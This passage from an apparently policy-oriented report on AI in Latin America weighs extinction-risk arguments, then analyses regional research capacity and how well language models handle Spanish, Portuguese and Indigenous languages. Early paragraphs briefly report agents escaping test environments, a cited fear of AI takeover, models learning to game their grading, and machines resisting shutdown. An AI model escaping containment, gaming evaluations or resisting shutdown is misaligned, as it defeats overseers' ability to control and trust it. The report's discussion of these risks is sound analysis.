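**Speculation.** The second premise was strongest in spring 2023 and has weakened since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but its evidence ends in late 2025, and agents have since broken out of test environments. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

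The warnings have also become more specific. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), a report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Khipu meets every two years, so only the São Paulo meeting and one more would fall within Christiano's three years, which run to the end of 2029.

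This is expert judgment, not measurement, and both men have been worried for years. A takeover is also not the same as extinction, and the agents that escaped did not seize power. But the second premise is only that nobody knows how likely extinction is, and the argument works only if extinction is very unlikely. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss in Latin America alone, which has roughly 650 million people, would be 650,000 lives. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, and anyone can justify anything by multiplying a made-up probability by a huge number, so there is good reason not to base a budget on this calculation. That doesn't justify assuming the chance is zero, since that figure would be made up too.

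Hendrycks's call to confront both kinds of risk answers the third premise, scarcity. Societies do manage several dangers at once. Chile, for example, prepares for earthquakes and vaccinates children without first settling which matters more. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned on both kinds of risk. According to its list of open letters, in October 2023 it published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice on licensing AI, aimed at both "present harms and emerging threats".

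Individual researchers, though, do face a trade-off. A doctoral student in Ecuador who spends four years on the inner workings of language models cannot spend them on detecting Chagas disease in blood samples, the subject of one of the Santiago posters. In a region with few such students, that is a serious loss. The trade-off is much less serious for regulators, because many of the same tools address both kinds of risk. Ebner and colleagues found that cooperation is most feasible in the near future on building capacity, reporting incidents and agreeing on classes of risk. A register of AI incidents would record a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition as well as an agent that broke into a hospital's computers. The declaration's signatories had already asked for classes of risk.

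The premise that extinction talk suits the firms is partly true. Of the 50 people shown on the extinction statement's page, 20 held posts at companies developing AI, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. An executive who says that the company's future products could end humanity is also saying that they will be extremely powerful. But the other 30 did not work for such companies, and according to the center's press release, leaders from Meta had not signed, so any publicity value was not enough to attract every firm.

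People who warn of AI catastrophe are suspected of opposite motives, either promoting AI or holding it back. Massare reported that companies accused Musk of backing the pause letter out of a personal interest in delaying their products, and that the Musk Foundation paid for nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's work. Both motives might be real in different people, but a suspicion that can be raised against any warning doesn't help us judge whether the warning is correct. It is also hard to see how the companies gain from the institute's later call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which several of them say they are trying to build.

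The experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues rated companies lowest of all the actors in AI governance, largely because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency, but still considered catastrophic risk urgent. Distrust of companies is a better reason to question their proposed remedies than to dismiss their warnings. If companies say that AI could kill everyone and then offer to write the rules themselves, a Latin American government should be suspicious of the offer, whatever it thinks of the danger.

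The last premise, about influence, is the one Latin Americans are best placed to judge, and it is correct as far as training goes. No regulator in Bogotá or Montevideo can stop a training run in Texas, but a researcher in Córdoba can test a chatbot for stereotypes, report the results to the education ministry, and perhaps see something change within a year.

But small states have influenced dangers they did not create. In 1967, Latin American governments agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the region, although none of them had any. Nuclear war is one of the risks to which the extinction statement compares AI. An agreement on red lines would need governments like these to vote for it and help check that others comply. Researchers can contribute too, because some safety research, such as the poster on editing a model's behaviour, needs only an open-weight model and a modest computer.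 The region seems to have a little influence over extinction risk, and it will have less if its scientists are missing from texts like the Manhattan Declaration.

How much of the conclusion holds depends on what "first" means. If it means that most of the region's researchers should work on present harms, the argument is good, because it rests on scarcity and influence and not on extinction being unlikely. Someone who fully agrees with Christiano could still think that a specialist in medical images in Guayaquil should carry on. The argument fails if "first" means that governments should leave the severe risks until they have solved the present ones. Bias and bad jobs will not be solved by any particular date, so governments would never get to the severe risks. The premise that would justify such a delay is that the danger is remote, and that premise has weakened most since 2023.

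## Research capacity: people, money and computing power

Researchers need much the same things whether they study bias in police software or machines that resist being switched off: a doctorate, a paid post, a grant, computing time and colleagues who will criticise the work. A country builds research capacity when enough people get all of these and stay. Professors with grants train the students who become the next professors, so capacity tends to grow where it already exists. It is also easy to lose, because a university needs four or five years to train a researcher to doctoral level and that person can resign at any time. A government that underfunds its laboratories for a decade therefore can't repair them with one year of better funding.

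### The baseline of 2019

In their report on the first meeting, Khipu's organisers wrote that Latin American countries spent an average of 0.7% of GDP on research and development, against 2.3% in other countries. They also used Stanford University's AI Index for 2019 to compare the region's share of the world's AI output with its share of people and wealth. The last two columns below show each share divided by the region's share of world population, so 1 is the world average per head.

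| Measure | Region's share of world total | Per head, if the region has 12% of world population | Per head, if it has 8.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 7% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| AI publications | about 3% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Citations of AI publications | about 2% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| AI patents since 1990 | 0.06% | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The organisers took the region's share of the world's population to be 12%, which is almost certainly too high. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 8.8%, and even that is a little high for about 650 million people. Using 8.8%, the region published about a third as many AI papers per head as the world average, rather than the quarter that 12% implies.

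The organisers rounded both numbers, so dividing 2% by 3% gives only a rough estimate that the average Latin American paper collected two-thirds as many citations as the average paper worldwide. If "roughly 3%" means 2.5% to 3.5% and "about 2%" means 1.5% to 2.5%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 43% to 100%. Even an exact ratio wouldn't measure quality, because researchers tend to cite people they have met or heard at conferences. Papers also need time to collect citations, so a region whose output is mostly recent will look weaker than it is.

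The region looks better when its output is compared with its spending. If it had 7% of world GDP and spent 0.7% of that on research, while the rest of the world spent 2.3%, it accounted for about 2.2% of the world's research money. It produced about 3% of the AI papers, or roughly a third more per research dollar than the world average. Some of that advantage is misleading, because companies do much of the research in rich countries and publish only part of it. Still, the region's researchers look underfunded rather than simply unproductive.

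Patents reflect the work of companies more than that of universities. The region's share of papers was 50 times its share of patents, which suggests that few local firms were turning AI research into inventions they wanted to patent. The patent count goes back to 1990, so it would hide any recent improvement.

### Papers and private investment since then

The best newer source is the Latin American AI Index, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN commission CEPAL have produced since 2023. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 countries. Chile ranks first for research, with 82 points out of 100 to Brazil's 56, but a Chilean centre helped choose the measures and their weights. Google and Amazon Web Services supported the work, and three signatories of the Montevideo Declaration, Luciana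 Benotti, Beatriz Busaniche and Laura Alonso Alemany, sat on the advisory committee. The raw counts come mostly from outside databases and are safer to use than the scores.

The 19 countries together published about 11,000 AI papers a year over five years. Brazil published 4,987 a year, or 45%, and Mexico 2,161. Chile published the most per million people, with 38, followed by Ecuador and Uruguay with 28 each and Brazil with 24, while Guatemala published 1.4. CENIA counted just over 2.5 million AI papers worldwide between 2019 and 2023 for a separate study in the same volume, which puts the region's share at about 2%. The two counts follow different rules, so this isn't evidence that the share has fallen from 3% in 2019, but it doesn't suggest that the region is catching up either.

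The gap is just as clear outside computing. CENIA's study also counted papers that use AI in fields such as medicine and biology, leaving out computer science, mathematics and the most closely related branches of engineering. It found 21,238 from the region, against about 314,000 from the United States, China, Canada and Spain combined. Per head, the region produced about a fifth as many as the four countries.

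Regional citation averages can mislead. Soto and colleagues report 27 citations per paper for the region, but they give every country equal weight, so Jamaica counts as much as Brazil. Weighting countries by their number of papers lowers the average to about 20. Jamaica has the highest average, 101, but it publishes 24 papers a year, so a single paper with 5,000 citations would add 42 to its five-year average. The index's explanation is that such countries have small but highly specialised research communities. That may be right, but one or two famous papers with a Jamaican co-author would produce the same result.

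On private money, Soto and colleagues report that the region has 6.6% of world GDP but receives 1.12% of world investment in AI. They elsewhere describe the gap as fourfold or sevenfold, but these two figures make it about sixfold. Argentina accounts for about half of the region's estimated total over the past decade, from only 87 of some 2,200 deals. Its deals averaged $82 million, against less than $4 million in Brazil, so a few very large ones probably explain Argentina's lead.

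Investment per head seems to have risen. Khipu's organisers put it at about $1.50 in Chile and Uruguay in 2019 and below $0.25 in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, compared with $150 in Israel. The index's ten-year totals work out at about $4 a year in Chile and $2 in Brazil. The sources may not count the same deals, so only the direction of the change is informative. This money goes to companies and doesn't fund doctoral students at public universities.

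### Doctorates, posts and steady careers

| Country | AI researchers active per year | Of these, steady publishers | AI doctoral programmes | GPUs in research computing | Authors in the main programme of top conferences, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11,500 | 1,850 | 8 | 2,586 | 69 |
| Mexico | 4,276 | 719 | 6 | 210 | 5 |
| Colombia | 1,896 | 244 | 1 | 181 | 5 |
| Chile | 1,331 | 202 | 8 | 18 | 38 |
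| Argentina | 1,164 | 146 | 3 | 93 | 8 |
| Ecuador | 1,043 | 112 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Peru | 1,024 | 75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uruguay | 171 | 21 | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Other 11 countries | about 785 | about 77 | 2 | 13 | 6 |

The figures come from Soto and colleagues. A steady publisher is someone who has published on AI in each of the last three years. A GPU is a specialised chip of the type researchers use to train most AI models.

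Training has improved the most. Accredited universities in eight countries now offer doctorates in AI, up from four a year earlier, and there are 29 programmes in all. Eleven countries have none, though students can also write a thesis on AI in an ordinary computer science department. Uruguay has no AI doctorate but publishes more AI papers per head than Brazil. Students in Honduras or Bolivia have few potential supervisors at home and probably have to go abroad to get a doctorate.

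The next stage, steady publishing, looks weaker. Between the last two editions of the index, the number of active AI researchers rose by about 15%, from 20,082 to 23,191, while the number of steady publishers rose by less than 3%, from 3,356 to 3,446. The comparison is rough because the index changed how it counts steady publishers between editions. In the latest figures, about 85% of active researchers are outside the steady group. Some of them are agronomists or radiologists who used AI for one project, and that is not a failure. Others are presumably students who published from their thesis and then found no post that let them continue. The database doesn't distinguish between these groups. A count of university posts would help more here than additional scores, but the index doesn't include one.

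About 7% of Peru's active researchers publish steadily, compared with 17% in Mexico. Peru has plenty of people who can write an AI paper but apparently few jobs that let them keep publishing.

Employing a researcher costs much more than holding an event. Soto and colleagues put the pay of a postdoctoral researcher in Chile at about $33,500 a year, nearly seven times the largest KHIPUx grant. Community organisations can bring students into the field and introduce them to each other, but only governments, universities and companies can employ them for a whole career.

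### Computing power

The index's inventory of research computers comes from SCALAC, a regional network for advanced computing, and lists capacity in teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. Brazil has 121,033 of the region's 146,582 teraflops, or 83%, though the figure in the index's key findings is "over 90%". Ten of the 19 countries have no high-performance computing.

The nine others have 3,161 GPUs in total, far too few to train a leading model even if pooled. Most researchers don't want to train one, however, and for them the number of researchers per GPU matters more. Brazil has about four active AI researchers per GPU, Uruguay about five, Mexico 20 and Chile 74.

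Chile has the most AI papers per head in the region, but the inventory lists only 18 GPUs there. The inventory leaves out computing time that groups rent from cloud companies or borrow from partners abroad, and Chilean researchers must be doing a good deal of both. Renting can evidently replace owning hardware for a while. It may be poor value over ten years, since it leaves no equipment behind when the grant ends, but a university that buys GPUs also has to pay for electricity and technicians, and replace the chips as they age.

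At Khipu's first meeting, Jeff Dean of Google offered every participant free use of five of the company's AI processors for several months, plus 20 more that Google could take back at any moment. If all 332 participants had accepted, they could have had 8,300 devices between them, more than twice the number of GPUs now in the index's inventory. Some participants used theirs to train BETO, a language model, on Spanish text alone, and released it publicly. The region already had people who could do this work, but the processors belonged to Google, and a few months is not long enough to build a laboratory around them.

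Many of the 31 researchers interviewed in eight countries for CENIA's study lacked the minimum resources to train models or process large amounts of data. The study recommends that universities share equipment and that governments negotiate cheaper access to commercial AI services. Soto and colleagues report nearly $200 million of public investment in data centres in 2025 and more than $8 billion in private plans over the next decade. However, a private data centre in Querétaro or Santiago does not help local researchers unless someone reserves part of it for them.

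### Conferences and emigration

The most important machine learning results appear at a few international conferences rather than in journals. Reviewers reject most papers submitted to the main programme, and workshops are easier to get into. Soto and colleagues counted authors from the region at 21 leading conferences in 2024, including NeurIPS and ICML. They found 133 in the main programmes, 107 of them from Brazil and Chile, and 283 in workshops and other side events. Twelve countries had no authors in a main programme.

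The number of main-programme authors differs between countries more than the size of their research communities would suggest. Mexico has three times as many active AI researchers as Chile but had five main-programme authors to Chile's 38. Panama had six, out of only 71 active researchers, but all six could have worked on the same paper. Steady institutional support may partly explain Chile's lead. RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, traces the centre to the national AI policy of 2021. One example can't prove that such policies work, and Chile is also richer than most of its neighbours.

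These are counts of people. Calculating the region's share of conference papers would also require the number of papers and authors from everywhere else, which the index doesn't report. No comparable count for the 2025 or 2026 conferences seems to be public yet, so the latest figures are from 2024.

Workshops matter more to some countries than to others. Colombia had 31 authors in side events and five in main programmes, and Mexico had 24 and five. The index identifies the LatinX in AI workshop as a regular venue for the region's work, so the volunteers who run it have probably raised these numbers. Attending a meeting can also encourage students. After Khipu's first meeting, the Brazilian researcher Beatriz Ribeiro, who had written about the difficulty of working with few resources, said that a successful academic career "seemed like a less impossible goal".

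The index probably leaves out emigrants. Its publication data come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that places authors by the institution named on the paper. A Chilean doctoral student in Toronto would count for Canada, and a German professor in Santiago for Chile. This rule works for measuring what Chile can do at home, but not how much talent it has produced. Guillermo Sapiro, who gave the keynote at Khipu in 2019, was an emigrant, born in Montevideo and working as a professor at Duke University in North Carolina.

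The best regional evidence on emigration is Soto and colleagues' analysis of LinkedIn data. Most Latin American countries lose more people with AI skills than they gain. The losses jumped in 2022 and look especially heavy in Argentina and Venezuela, but the analysis gives charts without totals, so the number of people who left is unclear. It also covers all AI workers, most of whom never write a paper, and depends on people keeping their profiles up to date.

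The index attributes the 2022 jump in departures to a lack of opportunities at home, because the jump coincided with a surge in AI's share of new hiring. But if local employers were hiring more AI specialists, opportunities at home were improving, so the inference is odd. A boom in the United States and Europe, with companies there outbidding local ones, would explain both the hiring and the departures. The cause matters because a ministry can create jobs but can't match Californian salaries.

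The region's pool of AI talent is also growing slowly. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills grew more than twice as fast worldwide as in Latin America, and Costa Rica was the only country in the region to outpace the world. The programme for the event that presented CEPAL's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) includes a panel on how to keep AI talent in the region. Its speakers came from LinkedIn, training and employment bodies and the Organization of American States, but none came from a university, although universities train the researchers who leave.

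Some researchers who leave still contribute to the region's work. Omar Florez of LatinX in AI worked for more than a decade at technology companies in the United States and now leads part of the work on a language model for Latin America. But emigrants can help in this way only if others have stayed to work with them.

### Why capacity matters for risk

In 2019, Khipu's organisers made an economic case for research. They wrote that 80% of Latin America's growth over the previous 15 years had come from having more workers, and that with birth rates falling, the region would need each worker to produce more. They described AI as the strongest tool available for raising productivity. They also argued that people close to a problem know more about it and are more motivated to solve it.

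The risk argument for research capacity starts with the systems that Latin Americans import. Suppose a hospital in Asunción buys a program that reads chest X-rays, and its maker reports 95% accuracy from tests on other patients and machines. Paraguayan patients may have more scars from old tuberculosis, and the hospital's equipment may be older, so the program could do worse there without anyone noticing. Countries need people who can check for such failures if they are to meet the declaration's demand that they detect dangerous systems early and suspend them.

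Such a check takes little computing power but needs skilled people and good data. If the program reads 910 of 1,000 local images correctly, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate is very unlikely to be 95%. But if only 50 of the images come from rural clinics and the program reads 46 of those correctly, the margin is about 7.5 points. The true rate for rural patients could then be anywhere from about 84% to nearly 100%, and the hospital doesn't know whether the program is safe for them. It needs more images with confirmed diagnoses, and a statistician who can spot the problem before doctors start relying on the program.

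Paraguay has 72 active AI researchers, of whom nine publish steadily. If a careful evaluation of an AI system takes two people three months, these nine researchers could complete 18 a year if they gave up teaching and all their own research. Specialists who don't publish on AI, such as statisticians, could help, but a country in this position will still use many systems that no local expert has examined. Soto and colleagues argue that countries without their own infrastructure and talent risk AI that is biased and poorly adapted to local needs. Yet none of the nine measures in the index's research score concerns testing, so a country could double its score without evaluating any imported systems.

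Researchers who make this argument would receive the money, so their argument deserves careful checking. One objection is that small countries don't need to test everything themselves. Regulators in the region often rely on approvals by the US or European medicines agencies, and nobody expects Honduras to repeat every drug trial. If American, British or European evaluators publish good tests of AI models, Honduras could use the results and spend its money on nurses instead of on its own tests.

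The objection is right about some dangers. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers depends very little on where the user lives. Testing for these abilities is expensive and often requires the developer's cooperation, which a laboratory in Tegucigalpa is unlikely to get. Repeating the work 19 times would be a waste. The warnings about extinction concern dangers of this kind, so they do not by themselves justify a full testing programme in every Latin American country.

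Foreign tests can tell a ministry what to look for, but where the danger depends on the people and institutions around a system, the ministry also needs results from its own country. A foreign evaluator will not test the Asunción hospital's X-ray program on that hospital's patients, or ask how the local police will use a list of face-recognition matches. A system that is fairly safe in English may also behave worse in other languages.

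A ministry that relies on evaluations done elsewhere still needs someone who can tell whether they apply. A report may cover an earlier version of the model than the one the ministry is buying, or leave out the use the ministry has in mind. An engineer in CENIA's interviews was reluctant to rest key decisions on "something I don't understand and cannot trace". An official with nobody to consult has the same problem with both the model and someone else's report on it.

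This leaves a case for a small, shared regional team that checks imported systems on local data and reads foreign evaluations critically, with a few people in each country who know the hospitals, schools and police. Fifty people would be about 1.5% of the region's steady AI publishers. At Chilean postdoctoral pay, they would cost less than $1.7 million a year, under 1% of the public money that went into data centres in 2025. Experienced evaluators would cost several times more, and the team would also need data and travel, but the total would still be small. The difficulty would be keeping them, because the companies whose systems they tested would be among those best able to hire them away.

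## Language coverage: how well models serve Latin American languages

Anyone testing an imported language model in Latin America has to choose which of the region's languages and dialects to test it in. Models handle standard Spanish and Portuguese well, know the everyday vocabulary of Spain better than that of Chile, and write Guaraní and Bribri badly. In 2023, Luciana Benotti complained that there were too few studies. Researchers have since published many on language, including one with data from a Khipu workshop, so this part of the regional position is now supported by measurements as well as signatures.

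### How a gap arises

Developers gather most of their training text from the web, which has a great many pages in Spanish and very few in Guaraní, so errors in Guaraní barely affect the average error that pre-training reduces. Scarce data affects more than grammar. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) identifies the pattern of internal activity that marks the helpful-assistant character in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The smaller a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the weaker this pattern was and the less it resembled the English one. Safeguards can also be weaker in languages with little data. Government AI safety institutes now test for this, but the nine languages they tested alongside English in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) did not include Spanish, Portuguese or any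 Indigenous language of the Americas.

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then predicts one token at a time. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters, find the pair of pieces that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text, add the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeat until it is full. If English dominates the sample, common English words become single tokens while Guaraní words stay split into several. According to teaching material from the University of New Mexico, GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens and the one OpenAI uses for GPT-5 has 200,019.

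The sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please", from the same material, takes 13 tokens in English with either vocabulary. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured how many more tokens other languages need, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Multiplying 13 by the average ratios gives estimates of the sentence's token count in other languages.

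| Language | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4's vocabulary | Tokens relative to English, newer vocabulary | Estimate for the ticket sentence, newer vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1.47 | 1.15 | 15 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 | 16 |
| Quechua | 1.76 | 1.59 | 21 |
| Guaraní | 2.53 | 2.11 | 27 |

A real translation could come out a few tokens higher or lower. The ratios also vary with the translator. Two Portuguese versions of the human rights text gave 1.15 and 1.22 with the same tokeniser. As the founder of a company that is designing its own tokeniser, Câmara has an interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the count.

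Companies charge for model access by the token, so a Paraguayan ministry that answers citizens in Guaraní pays about twice as much as it would for the same content in English. The text also takes up twice as much of the model's context window. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that, across ten models and 16 languages, accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls as the number of tokens per word rises.

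Fewer tokens don't always help, though. Quechua speakers build long words from a root and a string of suffixes. *Purisqanchikmanta*, "from our walking", has four parts: *puri*, *sqa*, *nchik* and *manta*. *QuechuaTok* (Contreras, 2026) reports that byte-pair encoding split the word into *puris* and *qanchikmanta*, cutting through the suffix *sqa*. On a test set of 15 words, byte-pair encoding found 7% of the true boundaries, while a tokeniser that Contreras had supplied with a list of 23 suffixes found 83%.

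Contreras then trained two small models to translate Spanish into Quechua, with the same design and the same 91,000 sentence pairs but different tokenisers for the Quechua. The standard measure, chrF, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its sequences of letters with those in a human translation. The model with the suffix list scored 41.1 and the other 35.1, even though the first used more tokens per sentence (18.6 against 11.4). Both translated poorly, and the better model also had a larger vocabulary, so the suffix list may not explain the whole difference. Still, a low token count can mean that the tokeniser stores frequent long words whole, without separating the parts that carry their grammar.

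More text would not remove the differences entirely. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compares tokenisers trained on single languages with the same amount of data and the same vocabulary size, and finds that some languages still need many more tokens than others for the same content. It attributes most of this to how a tokeniser's design interacts with features of the language. Developers can also add tokens to existing models, as Churchill and Skiena propose in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Their method reduces the number of tokens needed for 12 languages.

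Translated tests hide part of the gap. Developers work on what they measure, and many tests in other languages are translated from English. These tests show whether a model can reason in Spanish, but they contain few questions that only a Latin American would ask. Translation alone was not enough to adapt an American test of social bias for Spain, so *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) reworked the stereotypes and added new ones based on a public survey.

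Finally, the people who rate a model's answers in post-training may live far from its users. A rater in Madrid can tell whether a Spanish answer is polite and clear, but may not know that *flaite* is a Chilean insult for poor people, and so won't mark down an answer that uses it casually. This cause is the hardest to measure because developers rarely publish where their raters live.

### Spanish and Portuguese as large languages

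LatamQA is the largest test of what models know about Latin American culture. Karmim, Pino and colleagues built it at Chilean and French institutions and describe it in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). They started with Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile", and a sociologist removed the irrelevant ones. An open-weight model then wrote a question, an answer and some wrong alternatives from each remaining article. The 23,499 questions cover 20 countries. Examples include in which Mexican state the *memela* is a traditional dish (Puebla) and on which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay eat *ñoquis* (the 29th).

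The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with questions in each country's own language.

| Model | Brazil | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Spain's lead over Spanish-speaking Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 430B | 70.8 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
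| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Small | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 82.6 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |

Every model answered the Spanish-American questions better in Spanish than in an English translation. Most also did better in Portuguese than in English, but Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi scored higher in English by less than one point. The languages themselves are therefore not much of an obstacle. The problem is that the models contain less knowledge about Latin America than about Spain, even though Spain has far fewer people than Mexico.

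The lead may be partly due to the questions, since those about Spain come from different articles and may be easier. The scores for Latin America are also probably inflated, because Wikipedia is a standard source of training text and the models had very likely read the articles behind the questions. Questions about a bakery in Puebla with no Wikipedia article, or a neighbourhood festival documented mainly on Facebook, would be a harder test. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Spanish-American questions, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini.

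Models can also use more regional vocabulary than Latin Americans do. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) compares six models' answers to 54 questions with answers from people in the region. ChatGPT used an average of 0.29 words typical of Latin America per response, compared with 0.06 and 0.02 for the two groups of people. The test is small and most of the models are old, but the result suggests that a model's use of regional words is not good evidence that it knows the region.

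Regional researchers have contributed to other tests. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public ranking of models for Spanish varieties and the other languages of Spain and Latin America. Three of the 13 institutions involved are Latin American universities, in Córdoba, Mexico City and Montevideo.

### Regional varieties

The word *guagua* means "baby" in Chile and "bus" in Cuba. A health service that uses a chatbot to sort urgent messages from routine ones needs a model that accounts for which country a message came from and what the word means there.

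*It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo et al., 2025) tested nine models on seven varieties of Spanish with 30 multiple-choice questions. All nine were best at identifying the variety spoken in Spain, and only GPT-4o could recognise the variation across the language. Thirty questions are too few to conclude much about any one country.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) used a much larger source, a database in which local linguists marked the predominant words for 934 concepts in each country. Kawasaki tested ten models in two ways. In the yes-or-no test, the model had to say whether a person from a given country would typically use a given word. In the multiple-choice test, it had to pick from a list every word such a person would use.

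Countries often have several words for one thing, so a question on the multiple-choice test can have more than one correct answer. Kawasaki divided the number of words the model got right by the number of different words in either the model's answer or the linguists' answer, which gives 1 for a perfect match. Kawasaki then corrected for luck by subtracting the score expected from random picking and rescaling the rest so that a perfect answer still scores 1.

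The database lists six words for a car. Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. A model that defaults to Spain's usage and answers *coche* for both countries would score 1 for Spain and 0.33 for Argentina, because it gives only one of Argentina's three words. Random picking would score about 0.14 on average, so the Argentine score corrected for chance is (0.33 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 0.22.

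Nine of the ten models scored highest for Spain on multiple choice. The models averaged 0.38 for Spain and 0.33 for Argentina, and all ten scored lowest for Chile, between 0.13 and 0.15. Always choosing the first few options would have scored 0.14 overall, so the models showed almost no knowledge on the Chilean questions. Chile publishes more AI papers per head than any other country in the region, but this has evidently not improved how well foreign models know its slang.

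Country rankings depend a lot on the test. Equatorial Guinea, the Spanish-speaking country in Africa, came last in the yes-or-no test and third in multiple choice. Yes-or-no scores tended to rise with the amount of digital material a country has, and multiple-choice scores with how close its vocabulary is to Spain's. Some models also showed answer patterns that had little to do with geography. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never answered yes, so its accuracy was 51%, about chance. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 70%.

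Kawasaki asked the models about words but did not have them use the words in writing, so a model might fail this test and still pick up a user's vocabulary in conversation, or pass it and not do so. The models were small or, like GPT-4o, no longer new, and the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

### Indigenous languages

*Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7.2 million people speak a Quechua language and 6.5 million speak Guaraní, but only some 7,000 speak Bribri, in Costa Rica. The Ixtenco variety of Otomí, in Mexico, has fewer than 460 speakers. These languages have little written text compared with Spanish, and it often comes from an odd mix of sources. For Wayuunaiki, which about 420,000 people speak in Colombia and Venezuela, researchers collected 59,715 sentences from grammar books, short stories, a dictionary,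 the Bible and the Colombian constitution. The Nahuatl training data include colonial-era text, but the test is in a modern variety. Training material like this includes a good deal of scripture and law but may include little everyday language, such as a patient's description of a stomach ache.

AmericasNLP, a workshop series on language technology for Indigenous languages of the Americas, runs competitions in which teams work on the same data. In 2025, teams built systems to translate between Spanish and 13 Indigenous languages. For ten of these languages, the organisers used translations of an existing language-understanding test whose sentences were originally written in English. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. The table shows the best score for each language, which for most languages came from the organisers' own baseline system.

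| Language | Speakers | Spanish into the language | The language into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.2 million | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 million | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Aymara | 1.7 million | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Wayuunaiki | 420,000 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Awajún | 53,400 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Bribri | 7,000 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Otomí (Ixtenco) | under 460 | 12.8 | 20.8 |

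The scores are useful for comparing systems on one language, but not for ranking languages, because the tests use different kinds of text. Awajún, with 53,400 speakers, scores higher than Guaraní, which has more than a hundred times as many, but models probably don't handle it better. The Awajún test came from news and a dictionary, and the training data included news and other web material, whereas the Wayuunaiki test consisted largely of *Journey to the Center of the Earth*, with a story about Benjamin Bunny added.

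The starting system was a fine-tuned version of NLLB, Meta's open-weight translation model for about 200 languages. Only one of the three competing teams beat it, and only when translating into Quechua and out of Rarámuri. The organisers concluded that translation into Indigenous languages appeared to have reached "a performance plateau" with the data available.

One team also tried a general-purpose model, GPT-4o mini, giving it dictionary entries for every word, two sample translations, a whole grammar book and a draft to improve. Translating into Spanish, it scored an average of 26.4, almost the same as the team's specialised system at 26.6. Translating into the Indigenous languages, it scored 18.8, compared with 22.0 for the specialised system. A likely reason is that the model already writes fluent Spanish, so it can make good guesses from a rough draft, while a grammar book isn't enough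 for it to write fluently in a language like Bribri.

In 2026 the organisers set the harder task of writing captions in five Indigenous languages for pictures of the cultures concerned. Communities could use such captions in teaching materials, which are expensive to produce by hand. Eight teams submitted 27 systems. Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) reported in July, in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*, that the task "remains largely unsolved". The best systems wrote understandable captions, but these lacked detail and, more importantly, knowledge of the culture pictured.

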